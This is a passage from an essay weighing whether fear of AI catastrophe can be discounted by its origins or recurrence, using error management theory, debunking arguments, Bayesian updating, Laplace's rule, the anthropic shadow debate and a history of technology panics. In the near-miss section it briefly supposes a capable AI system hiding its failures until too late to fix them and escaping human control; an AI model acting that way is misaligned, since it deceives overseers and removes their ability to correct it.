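Error management theory offers a reason why evolution would leave us with this tilt. There are two ways to be wrong about a danger, and they rarely cost the same. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. If running away guarantees safety, the animal should run whenever

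chance of a lion > cost of running ÷ cost of an attack.

If running from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. An animal that runs from noises just above this threshold will be wrong about 99 times in 100, even though it is not malfunctioning.

Both sides can use this theory. A sceptic can say that when our ancestors ran, there was usually no lion, so a feeling of alarm is a poor guide to whether there is one. A worrier can say that our ancestors were right to run. Both are correct, because the sceptic is talking about the chance of a lion and the worrier about what to do given that chance. The theory gives no reason to put the chance above 1 per cent, but it shows that 1 per cent can be enough to justify running when running takes little effort.

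Nesse restricts the principle to cases where the response does little harm, and people disagree about whether AI is one of them. Checking a system for dangerous behaviour before its release does fairly little harm. Halting AI development might do a great deal, if the technology would otherwise have cured diseases. In a formal model from *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), an animal's best bias towards one response depends on the difference between the harms of the two possible errors, but how much effort it should put into telling danger from safety depends on their sum. This implies that if wrongly stopping AI and wrongly building it would be about equally terrible, we would have little reason to lean either way and a lot of reason to find out more.

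Error management theory also fits badly with a premise of the origin version, that the fear would exist whether or not the danger was real. The theory describes fears that work like an oversensitive smoke detector, which goes off when someone burns toast but goes off more reliably when the house is on fire. Its alarm is weak evidence of a fire. The sceptic needs the fear of machines to be like a detector that is stuck on, whose alarm is no evidence at all.

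The sceptic could reply that fear evolved to protect us from predators such as lions, so it doesn't respond to how dangerous software actually is. That may well be right, and if so, the feeling is not evidence for or against AI risk.

### What films do to the imagination

Fiction is a better candidate for a source of fear that doesn't track real danger, because screenwriters include killer robots when they are exciting, regardless of how likely they are. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* describes one result, which it calls "good-story bias". If we judge what is plausible from films and novels, we will overestimate the likelihood of the kinds of future that make good stories.

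Good-story bias can make people worry too little as well as too much. A war in which a few brave humans defeat an army of robots, as in *The Terminator*, makes a good film, so we should put less trust in our sense that the war and the human victory are plausible. We may underestimate the chance of a disaster that kills everybody quickly and without warning, because it would make a very dull film.

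Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), long before today's chatbots. He wrote that more than half the time, when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He wanted people to leave such fiction out of the discussion because authors invent and select events to suit a story, so the events are not a sample of what really happens.

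If a scriptwriter's choices are not evidence of what AI will do, then the existence of *The Terminator* is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Some critics still draw a conclusion about AI from the film when they say that the whole idea of dangerous AI comes from it and expect this to settle the matter.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Logic textbooks describe the genetic fallacy as judging a belief by where it came from. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the usual reasoning for calling this a fallacy back at least to a 1938 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. On this reasoning, the fallacy confuses how someone came upon an idea with what justifies it. If a politician supports gun control only because she read in a study that voters would like it, her motive may lower our opinion of her, but we can't judge from it whether gun control is a good idea.

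The gun-control example comes from Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). Klement thinks the textbooks are too strict. If you believe that the cat is on the mat because you looked at it in good light, the origin of your belief is an excellent reason to think it true. It is harder to show that a belief is false from its origin. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, but it is right half the time, so learning that someone's belief came from one gives us no reason to think the belief false. We would have such a reason only if the source were what Klement calls "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such sources are rare, but suggests teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything as a possible example.

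A sceptic might argue that fear is an anti-reliable source, meaning one that is wrong more often than right. If the animal in Nesse's example thought "that is a lion" each time it ran, it would be wrong 99 times in 100. This seems to me the most promising way to argue from a fear's origin to the conclusion that what people fear is false. But the argument requires knowing how often fears of this kind turn out to be wrong. A sceptic who provides that number is arguing from the track record, and the psychology then explains that record rather than adding a separate argument.

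Klement also describes a case where explaining a belief's origins does defeat an argument for it. People sometimes argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. Some students defend the historical claims of Christianity to him in this way. It is fair to answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief at least as well. This answer removes that argument for Christianity, though it doesn't show that Christianity is false. The same reply works against anyone who says that people have feared their creations for centuries, so the fear must have some basis. Frightening claims spread more easily than pleasant ones, which gives us another explanation of why this fear has lasted.

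The phrase "you only believe that because" is also ambiguous. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who thinks his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. His memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Every belief has causes, so finding one is not enough to discredit a belief. The critic has to show that the cause is unrelated to whether the belief is true.

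### The man who dreamt about his brakes

A man wakes from a vivid dream in which his car was rolling downhill and he couldn't stop it. He is convinced that the brakes have failed, though they seemed fine when he last drove, the day before. His wife points out that he is worried only because of the dream, and that a dream is not evidence about brakes.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can count against a belief. Rebutting gives a reason to think the belief false, while undercutting removes a reason for holding it. The wife has undercut her husband's belief. He should go back to what he would have thought without the dream, perhaps that a ten-year-old car has a small chance of brake trouble on any given morning. He shouldn't conclude that the brakes are in especially good order.

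He takes the car to a mechanic anyway. If she tests the brakes and finds them sound, she has shown that his belief is false. But if she finds fluid leaking from a brake line, he has good reason to worry, even though a dream sent him to the garage. His wife would then be wrong to say that he was worried only because of a dream.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of what the wife was doing at breakfast:

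1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth of the claim.
3. So the person is not justified in believing it.

Kahane was writing mainly about moral beliefs, but he says such arguments can target beliefs of any kind. They are harder to get right than they look, because they must also rule out a cause that does track the truth. Suppose the pedal felt slightly soft on the drive home, and the man barely noticed but dreamt about it that night. The dream would still explain his worry, but it would no longer be off-track. The fear that technology could destroy civilisation raises the same problem, if it did take hold after people had seen the weapons of the First World War.

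A belief that began for reasons unrelated to its truth can also be justified if the person later finds good reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Someone might suggest that the disease explains his views on alienation. Even if it gave him the idea, it might have led him to look for good reasons, and he might have kept believing it because of them. The debunker has to show that the disease also produced Marx's reasons, or find something wrong with them.

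Even a successful argument of this kind only undermines the justification for a belief, without showing that the belief is false. Kahane points out that people on both sides of a dispute may hold their beliefs for bad reasons.

His examples also have an advantage that the AI sceptic lacks. Kahane assumes that evolution doesn't track moral truth, but he accepts the common view that it had to make our senses reliable about the physical world. Ancestors who couldn't tell where a cliff ended, for example, were less likely to survive and have children. Whether something will kill you is also a question about the physical world, so a sceptic who points out that our fears evolved must also explain why an evolved fear would be wrong about AI in particular. The best answer is probably that our ancestors never met anything like AI.

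### What this does to the AI risk argument

Anyone who fears AI because they have seen *The Terminator*, or because the idea gives them a bad feeling, is in the same position as the man at breakfast. They should give the film or the feeling little or no weight. The origin version succeeds in these cases, which probably include many people.

The AI risk argument is more like the mechanic's report. Someone may become interested in it through films and then find reasons for it that do not depend on films. To undercut those reasons, a sceptic has to explain why each premise would seem true even if it were false. This is harder for some premises than others. We don't need a theory of fear to explain why people think companies are trying to build AI that outperforms us, since the companies say they are. The claim that most goals are easier to reach with more resources is also true of people, firms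 and governments, so its plausibility does not seem to depend on horror films.

The claim that people could not stop a sufficiently capable system is much more vulnerable to this kind of argument. Nobody has seen humanity lose a contest with a machine that was better at everything, so we have to imagine one, and much of what we imagine comes from films. The claim that some systems will end up with goals nobody intended falls somewhere in between. It is partly a technical matter, but a person who expects inventions to turn on their inventors may accept it too quickly. Someone who finds that they were 90 per cent sure of either claim mainly because it felt right should become less sure.

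Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of which premises people disagree about. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Most of the disagreement about that risk was over forecasts and over cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, is an optimist, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that controlling a superintelligent system is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They differ over matters such as how quickly AI will improve and whether we could recover from a failure.

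Bias could do harm on questions like these because the evidence leaves a lot to judgment. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers on all AI topics left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with a tenth of their factual ones, and a biased assumption is harder to challenge when it is unstated. But the risk of bias applies to LeCun as much as to Yampolskiy. One of LeCun's stated premises is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and a person might believe that because it is comforting.

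The same study gives little support to the idea that pessimists have feelings instead of arguments. Pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. These counts don't show whether the premises were good, and a longer argument has more ways to go wrong. The researchers do not judge the arguments or guess at anyone's motives.

### Does bias choose the arguments?

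A sceptic can accept all this and still reasonably reply that people don't come across arguments at random. Fear may determine where they look for arguments, which ones they improve, and which ones their audience believes. Bias could then shape the whole debate even if every argument in it were honest and drew nothing from films.

Suppose the man with the dream visits ten garages and brings home the only report of a fault. Each mechanic was honest but had a 10 per cent chance of reporting a fault in good brakes. If the brakes are good, the chance that at least one of the ten would report a fault is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. His wife should hardly be impressed by the report, even though it is well written and she can't find a mistake in it. She most needs to know how many garages he visited.

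Something similar may have happened with AI. Clever people have been looking for ways AI could end in disaster since at least I. J. Good. They will have dropped the arguments with obvious holes, so any holes in the remaining ones will be hard to spot. Audiences may then have favoured the pessimists for sounding competent, as Boyer and Parren's participants did. The subject may also attract worriers. Fessler and colleagues found a very weak correlation between seeing the world as dangerous and believing statements about hazards, but they couldn't tell which caused which.

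I think this is the best version of the origin argument, and that it justifies some discount. A persuasive case for disaster is weaker evidence if people searched hard for one than if they stumbled on it. But the discount matters most to those who have to take the case on trust. If the wife can go to the garage and see the fluid dripping, it no longer matters how many garages her husband tried. The origin argument also doesn't show which premise of the case is wrong, so we still have to examine the premises.

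The other difficulty is that people also search for reassurance. A man who wants to sell his car might visit ten garages until one says that the brakes are fine. It is easy to think of a motive for almost any opinion about AI. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, which gives them good reason to reward arguments for continuing to develop AI. Their critics answer that the companies might also profit from alarm because talk of superhuman machines is good advertising, as Ball suspects.

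There are psychological reasons for complacency too. People who live with regular small floods tend to treat those as the worst that can happen, and prepare for nothing larger. If we judge risks by experience, we will underrate the risk of human extinction in particular, since nobody has experienced it. Even Boyer and Parren's results suggest a reason to withhold warnings as well as a reason to give them. Their participants thought that people who gave warnings were competent but not very pleasant, so someone who wants friends at work may keep a worry to themselves.

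Each side can therefore explain the other's beliefs by bias. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines this way of dismissing people who disagree with us, which can also apply uncomfortably to our own beliefs. If a sceptic says that fear makes people overestimate the danger, and a worrier says that wishful thinking makes them underestimate it, both may be right. We then need to know which effect is larger, and we can't learn that by listing more biases.

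Fessler and colleagues' experiments can't show whether people are biased towards alarm overall, because they compared two ways of stating facts and included no false warnings. A better test would take a large number of warnings and reassurances, chosen without knowing how they turned out, and compare them with what happened. If the warnings proved wrong far more often than the reassurances, that would suggest a net bias towards alarm. The test would also have to allow for dangers that people averted because somebody warned them, and for the possibility that the bias varies by danger, with people too nervous about food additives, for example, but too relaxed about pandemics. A single figure for human fearfulness might therefore be of little use for AI.

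## How far should recurrence move a probability?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then learns that people have worried about machines taking over since at least 1863. How much they should change their estimate depends on what they have learned. "We have heard this before" can mean that the fear keeps coming back, that earlier warnings proved wrong, that the years have passed without such a catastrophe, or that humanity is still here. Each of these facts needs its own calculation, and the results differ a lot.

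The calculations all rest on Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

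The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a random American who was alive at the start of 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans died that year, so the odds that this person died are about 1 to 114. Learning that the person was at least 75 raises the odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about ten, because 57 per cent of those who died were that old, compared with less than 6 per cent of those who lived. If being at least 75 had been equally common in both groups, learning the person's age would not have changed the odds.

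### The fear by itself

People keep imagining machines that overthrow their makers. Perhaps almost any society with machines would come up with this idea, since machines are powerful and storytellers need villains. If so, the fear is equally likely whether or not the danger from AI is real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the danger was real would still think so after learning that the fear recurs.

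The two chances might not be exactly equal. The table shows what happens to a starting probability of 10 per cent under different assumptions.

| Chance of the fear if the danger is real | Chance of the fear if it is unreal | Likelihood ratio | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 10 per cent |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9.2 per cent |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 10.9 per cent |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 5.3 per cent |
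| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 18 per cent |

If the fear was very likely to arise whether or not the danger is real, its recurrence can't change the probability of danger much. A sceptic who wants recurrence to lower that probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent needs the fear to be eleven times as likely if the danger is unreal. Since no probability exceeds 1, the fear would then have at most a one in eleven chance of arising if machines are dangerous. It is hard to see why people who were going to face dangerous machines would be so unlikely to think of them in advance.

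Recurrence counts against a danger only if the fear is more likely to recur when the danger is unreal than when it is real. Suppose a village has told stories for generations about a monster in the woods that has never hurt anyone. The monster probably doesn't exist, because a real one would have hurt somebody by now. But this reasoning only works for dangers that people have had a chance to encounter. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have encountered a machine cleverer than they were, so stories about such machines would have survived whether or not the danger was real.

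What AI systems do in the 2030s cannot have affected what Mary Shelley wrote in 1818, so the fear and the danger can be connected only if something older influenced both. One candidate is the difficulty of giving power to someone else and keeping control of how they use it. People who employed servants or hired soldiers have long faced this difficulty, and it might apply equally to AI. If the stories come from that difficulty, the likelihood ratio is a little above 1, but if they come from a taste for monsters, it is about 1.

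The top row of the table shows the origin version of the argument in numbers. A sceptic who relies on that version can't also count the stories as evidence of safety.

### Twenty failed warnings

A record of failure is better evidence than a record of fear. The standard way to turn such a record into a probability comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Simply using the fraction of past successes gives silly answers for short records, because three sunrises out of three would make the next one certain. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that before we look, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It follows that

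chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, says we can understand the formula by imagining that we had seen two extra trials before we started, one a success and the other a failure.

Suppose there have been 20 warnings of technological catastrophe and none came true. The chance that the next one comes true is then 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. If 8 had come true, the chance would be 9/22, or 41 per cent. Both tallies are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on how many past warnings came true. Even a 4.5 per cent chance is not very reassuring when the warning is about everyone dying.

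The 4.5 per cent is partly a product of the formula, though. With no trials at all, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Davidson, who was estimating when researchers would build AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, points out that the rule would have given them a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year of trying and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99 per cent.

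Starting from a more sensible probability solves this problem. In the simplest version of Davidson's method, a starting chance of 1 in N should become 1 in (N + F) after F failures. After 20 failed warnings, 1 in 2 falls to 1 in 22, and 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 30, about 3.3 per cent. But 1 in 100 falls only to 1 in 120, because someone who already expected 99 warnings in 100 to fail learns very little from 20 failures.

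A record of failed warnings should most affect people who thought such warnings were usually right, and there can't be many of them. Someone who already thought catastrophes were rare may well be right to give an AI catastrophe a low probability, but that probability is low mostly because of the earlier belief, and the 20 failures lower it much less than they seem to when listed.

This assumes that the 20 warnings are separate trials. If one expert predicts a famine, 19 newspapers repeat the prediction, and the famine doesn't come, only one prediction has failed. With no successes in a single trial, Laplace's rule gives 1/3 rather than 1/22. If the 20 warnings go back to five independent sources, they count as roughly five trials, and the rule gives 1/7, about 14 per cent. The list of writers who warned about machines needs the same correction, since many of them had read one another.

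Warnings can also overlap when nobody copied anybody. If twenty demographers independently predict the same famine and it fails to arrive, we learn that demographers' methods can mislead them, but we should count one false alarm rather than 20. The thousands of doctors who warned about tobacco should likewise count as one correct warning, or a list of dangers that people ignored would become as inflated as a list of panics.

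Statisticians have a rough correction for correlated outcomes: n trials with an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, 20 warnings carry about as much information as four independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for technology scares, but it is surely not zero, since many of them share assumptions about how people behave or how fast resources run out.

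Laplace knew that his rule was for people who had only the count. He calculated that 5,000 years of sunrises gave odds of more than 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. For AI, the count gives a starting probability, which we then have to adjust for what we know about AI. Suppose a count of 20 failed warnings gives 4.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 21. Evidence about how AI systems behave that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the odds to 5 to 21, or about 19 per cent. From the same starting point, equally strong evidence against the danger would lower them to 1 to 105, or a little under 1 per cent.

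### When to start the clock

Butler wrote his letter to The Press in 1863, and machines have not taken over in the 163 years since. Suppose that, if the danger is real, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent each year, which is roughly Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade, spread evenly. The chance of 163 years without a catastrophe would then be 0.99¹⁶³, or about 0.19, compared with 1 if there is no danger. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.19, which lowers a starting probability of 10 per cent that the danger is real to 2.1 per cent.

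That large drop doesn't depend on how often people were afraid. The 163 years without a catastrophe would lower the probability just as much if nobody had ever worried about machines.

But a year without a catastrophe is evidence against the risk only if a catastrophe was possible that year. In 1863 there were no computers, and no machine could have outwitted people. If systems capable of causing a catastrophe have existed only since 2023, we have had three years of real exposure. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.99³, or 0.97, so an initial probability of 10 per cent falls only to 9.7 per cent.

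Davidson faced the same problem with attempts to build AI that can match people, and called the year the count should begin the "regime start-time". He mostly used 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, but he also tried 2000, because computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable around then. He wanted to know when researchers would succeed, not when something would go wrong, but his dates still show how much the start date matters.

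| Start of exposure | Quiet years by 2026 | Chance of this if the hazard is 1 per cent a year | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863, Butler's letter | 163 | 0.19 | 2.1 per cent |
| 1956, Dartmouth | 70 | 0.49 | 5.2 per cent |
| 2000, affordable computing power | 26 | 0.77 | 7.9 per cent |
| 2023, recent AI systems | 3 | 0.97 | 9.7 per cent |

The later dates fit the AI risk argument much better, because the argument is about systems more capable than people, and nothing built in 1956 or 2000 was close to that. Some people who worry about AI would go further and say that exposure has not begun, because today's systems still can't do everything people can. If so, the years without a disaster are no evidence against the risk, and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

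Sceptics have two good replies. One is that we should count occasions for harm rather than years. AI systems now do an enormous amount of work every day, so even three years contain a vast number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. This track record is strong evidence against the kinds of harm that any one of those occasions could have produced. It is weaker evidence about a system that can escape human control, if none of the systems doing the work could.

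Sceptics also reply that if anyone can move the start date, worriers can never be shown to be wrong. If no disaster has happened by 2036, somebody will say that the systems of 2026 were never the dangerous kind. Worriers can answer this by stating now what a system would have to be able to do to set the start date, and then keeping to that standard. Those who won't do so can't fairly complain if people stop listening.

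Scott Alexander defends the worriers in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, written later in the same year as his essay on coffee. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug and a doctor who warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him not to go higher, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, is fine each time, and calls the doctor a fraud. Then he takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right throughout, because he said only that each dose might be harmful.

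Alexander thinks critics of AI safety have made the patient's mistake. During the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, some of them argued that people had worried about systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, had been wrong both times, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. In Alexander's view, each safe system showed only that systems of that size were safe.

Every drug is toxic at some dose, but people disagree about whether every line of AI development leads to catastrophe at some level of capability, which weakens the comparison. Alexander supports his assumption by saying it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is fair, but it shows only that AI will become dangerous in some way, as cars and chemistry are, not that it will escape human control.

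He does say when we should trust someone less for repeating a warning. His example is Penny Panic, who announces before every election that if the Republicans win, they will abolish democracy. There is no reason to think this becomes more likely with each election until it is certain, so she can't use the doctor's defence. How much less we should trust her depends on how confident she was. Suppose we start with even odds between Penny and a friend who thinks there is practically no risk. If she gives a 2 per cent chance of dictatorship per term, three terms without one reduce the chance that she is right from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If she says 90 per cent, they reduce it to about 0.1 per cent.

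The same is true of AI. If the hazard were 50 per cent a year, the chance of three quiet years would be only one in eight, so three such years would lower a 10 per cent starting probability for that claim to 1.4 per cent. If the claimed hazard were 1 per cent a year, even ten quiet years would lower the same starting probability only to 9.1 per cent. The modest forecasts that exasperated John Mueller do become less credible with time, but very slowly. And if the hazard rises as systems become more capable, early quiet years are even weaker evidence about later ones.

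Many warnings don't come with a date, which makes them hard to score. Butler expected machines to win "in the course of ages", so he isn't wrong yet. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, which statisticians call "censored" cases. The researchers don't know how long these patients will live, but if they leave these patients out, they will badly underestimate how long people survive.

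*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) applies this to forecasts of events with no fixed date, using data from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A question settles early if the event happens early, but may stay open for years if the event has not happened. If we look only at settled questions, events seem to come sooner than forecasters expected, even if the forecasters were perfectly accurate. The distortion comes from how people put the data together, so it is easy to remove.

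For old warnings, it is better to record how many years each danger has had a real chance to appear and has not than to drop every undecided case or mark every one as a failure. Dropping them all makes the people who gave the warnings look more reliable than they were, and marking them all as failures is unfair to those people. Under the better method, a warning from 1863 about clever machines may contribute three years to the record, even though it was published 163 years ago.

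### Warnings that nobody could live to confirm

If an engineer in some past century had correctly warned that a new invention would kill everyone, and people had ignored the warning, nobody would be left to record that the engineer was right. If people had listened and abandoned the invention, the warning would now look like a false alarm. A list of extinction warnings therefore never includes a confirmed success, however many of the dangers were real.

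Koçak and colleagues mapped the arguments of podcast guests, six of whom complained that people have become complacent about AI, partly because no catastrophe has happened before. It is hard to say whether our survival should reassure us, because the answer depends on observation selection effects, distortions in evidence that arise because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that such an effect makes us underestimate how likely the worst natural disasters are. They consider a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years, and assume that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, making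 550 inhabited planets in all. Only 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

The gap is larger for deadlier events. If nobody could survive an eruption, anyone alive to check would find no eruptions in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out. They call the part of history that we could not have observed the "anthropic shadow."

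Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* They thought that the Earth's survival for billions of years could not, by itself, show that such disasters are rare, so they used the planet's age instead. If disasters regularly sterilised whole regions of space, observers would mostly live on planets that had formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters occur less than once every billion years.

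Ćirković and colleagues used this argument against a reassurance about particle colliders. When people feared that colliders might destroy the Earth, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues said this should give us "no comfort", because if a collision had destroyed the Earth, we wouldn't be here to discuss it.

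Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this line of thought is a mistake. Our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't have had different evidence. We know that no disaster has killed everyone, and this is more likely if such disasters are rare.

He starts with an example about a coin. Jacob wants to find out how often his coin lands heads, so he flips it many times while his dog watches. Each time the dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she will bark, but she never does. Jacob has counted the heads himself, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. If he didn't know the count, her silence could suggest that there weren't many heads.

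A second version of the example replaces heads with volcanic eruptions and barking with the end of life on Earth. Jill, a Martian whose own planet is in no danger, counts eruptions on Earth and finds that none ended life there. Like Jacob, she can take the observed frequency as a good estimate. Her neighbour Jack lives on Earth and has the same records and the same facts about volcanoes. They differ only in that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas can't see why that should tell either of them anything about eruptions, so Jack can trust the record if Jill can.

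The figure of 5.5 is correct, on Thomas's account, but it answers a different question. If we already knew that the chance of an eruption was one in two, we should expect survivors to find eruptions in only one period out of eleven. But we are in the opposite position, since we know what the record contains and want to find the chance. Suppose the record covers eleven periods, with one eruption that humanity survived. The probability of that record is

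11 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰ × 0.1,

where p is the chance of an eruption in each period and 0.1 is the chance of surviving it. If p is 1/11, this comes to about 0.039. If p is 1/2, it comes to about 0.0005, roughly 70 times less. The chance of survival multiplies both results by 0.1, so it has no effect on the comparison, and the record supports the lower figure.

Thomas thinks the shadow seems plausible because of misleading comparisons. If a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of them will have died of a heart attack, and she learns nothing about the diet from this. But if she had picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a lot. Nobody searched the universe for a planet with survivors and then showed it to us, so our case need not resemble the first study.

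Thomas grants that one step is controversial. A fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and some philosophers think this affects what a person should infer from being alive as a particular individual. Suppose you know everything about the world except who you are. Learning that you are Jacob would then favour a world with ten people over a world with a hundred, because you had a better chance of being Jacob in the smaller one. If we have to apply that sort of reasoning first, even ordinary conclusions about coins and volcanoes may need adjusting. Thomas would rather trust the ordinary conclusions without first settling the strange case. That seems reasonable, although philosophers who study these puzzles still disagree about them.

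The dispute matters a great deal for asteroids but very little for AI. Under the earlier assumptions, exposure began in 2023 and a real danger would mean a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year. Three years of survival then lower a 10 per cent probability to 9.7 per cent if Thomas is right, and leave it at 10 per cent if Ćirković and colleagues are right that survival is not evidence either way. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that it is generally hard to learn about man-made dangers from the distant past.

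The disagreement matters more to someone who wants to count 20 failed extinction warnings against the next one. On Thomas's view, they can apply Laplace's rule to these warnings as they would to any others, provided that each warning concerned something that could have happened by now. On the other view, the failures are no evidence at all, because nobody would have survived to see an extinction warning come true. On either view, failed warnings of famine, war or pandemic can count against later ones, because even a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave billions of people to record that somebody had predicted it.

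We can't observe our own extinction, but we can study smaller disasters and near misses instead. Ćirković and colleagues suggest several such sources of evidence for natural hazards. Geologists can use counts of small asteroid impacts to estimate the number of large ones, or compare craters on the Earth with those on other planets. Astronomers can watch for exploding stars in other galaxies. The volcanic eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago may even have been a near miss, because it conceivably cut the human population to about 1,000.

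Near misses are useful for estimating risk because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a danger has produced five near misses in 50 years, and each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. One near miss every ten years at those odds is a risk of about 1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving all five was 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so survival is unsurprising and is not much reason to feel safe. Most of the uncertainty is in the 10 per cent figure. People who think good safeguards stopped each accident will put it much lower than people who think it was luck.

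Smaller disasters help us estimate the probability of large ones only if both have the same causes. Big and small asteroids follow the same orbital mechanics, and even there Ćirković and colleagues are unsure where to begin the extrapolation. It is much less clear that an AI system that deletes a company's files is a small version of one that nobody can switch off. A sceptic will say that we fix failures like deleted files as we go along, as we do with other software. Someone more worried will reply that a sufficiently capable system would hide its failures until it was too late to fix them, so a good record with minor accidents might be falsely reassuring.

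Astronomers now learn more about future asteroid impacts by searching the sky for objects that cross the Earth's path than by studying old craters. They also know a good deal about what is in our part of the galaxy, which gives us a reason beyond our survival so far to think that no black hole will swallow the Earth tomorrow.

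## How many past technology fears were false alarms?

A sceptic who wants a track record needs more than a list of scares that sound funny now. Some scares on the usual lists were false alarms, meaning the harm didn't come and wouldn't have come even without precautions. Others were right or partly right, and some are still open. The few researchers who have tried to count them put the share of true warnings anywhere from zero to nearly nine in ten.

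### Radio

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The keenest were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept less well, and had worse general health. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Preston because hardly anyone shares her worry now, and many parents would be delighted if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

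Radio spread quickly. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922, 1.5 million a year later and 44 million by 1940. In 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and the children in them listened for one to three hours a day. A writer in the New York Times worried that the body could not "be kept up at the jazz rate forever". Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, complained in 1935 that no lock would keep radio out of the home. She also noticed that films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks had frightened parents in much the same way, so the observation that these fears recur is itself at least 90 years old.

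Orben, a psychologist, describes technology panics, periods of intense public worry about a new technology, as a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, and people blame it for some change in society that already troubles them.
2. Politicians take up the cause, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for the answer.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. They ask whether the new one harms children in general, and only later which children and which content.
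4. The research moves too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives, and everyone starts again.

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictions on their content. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and politicians later blamed it on television and video games.

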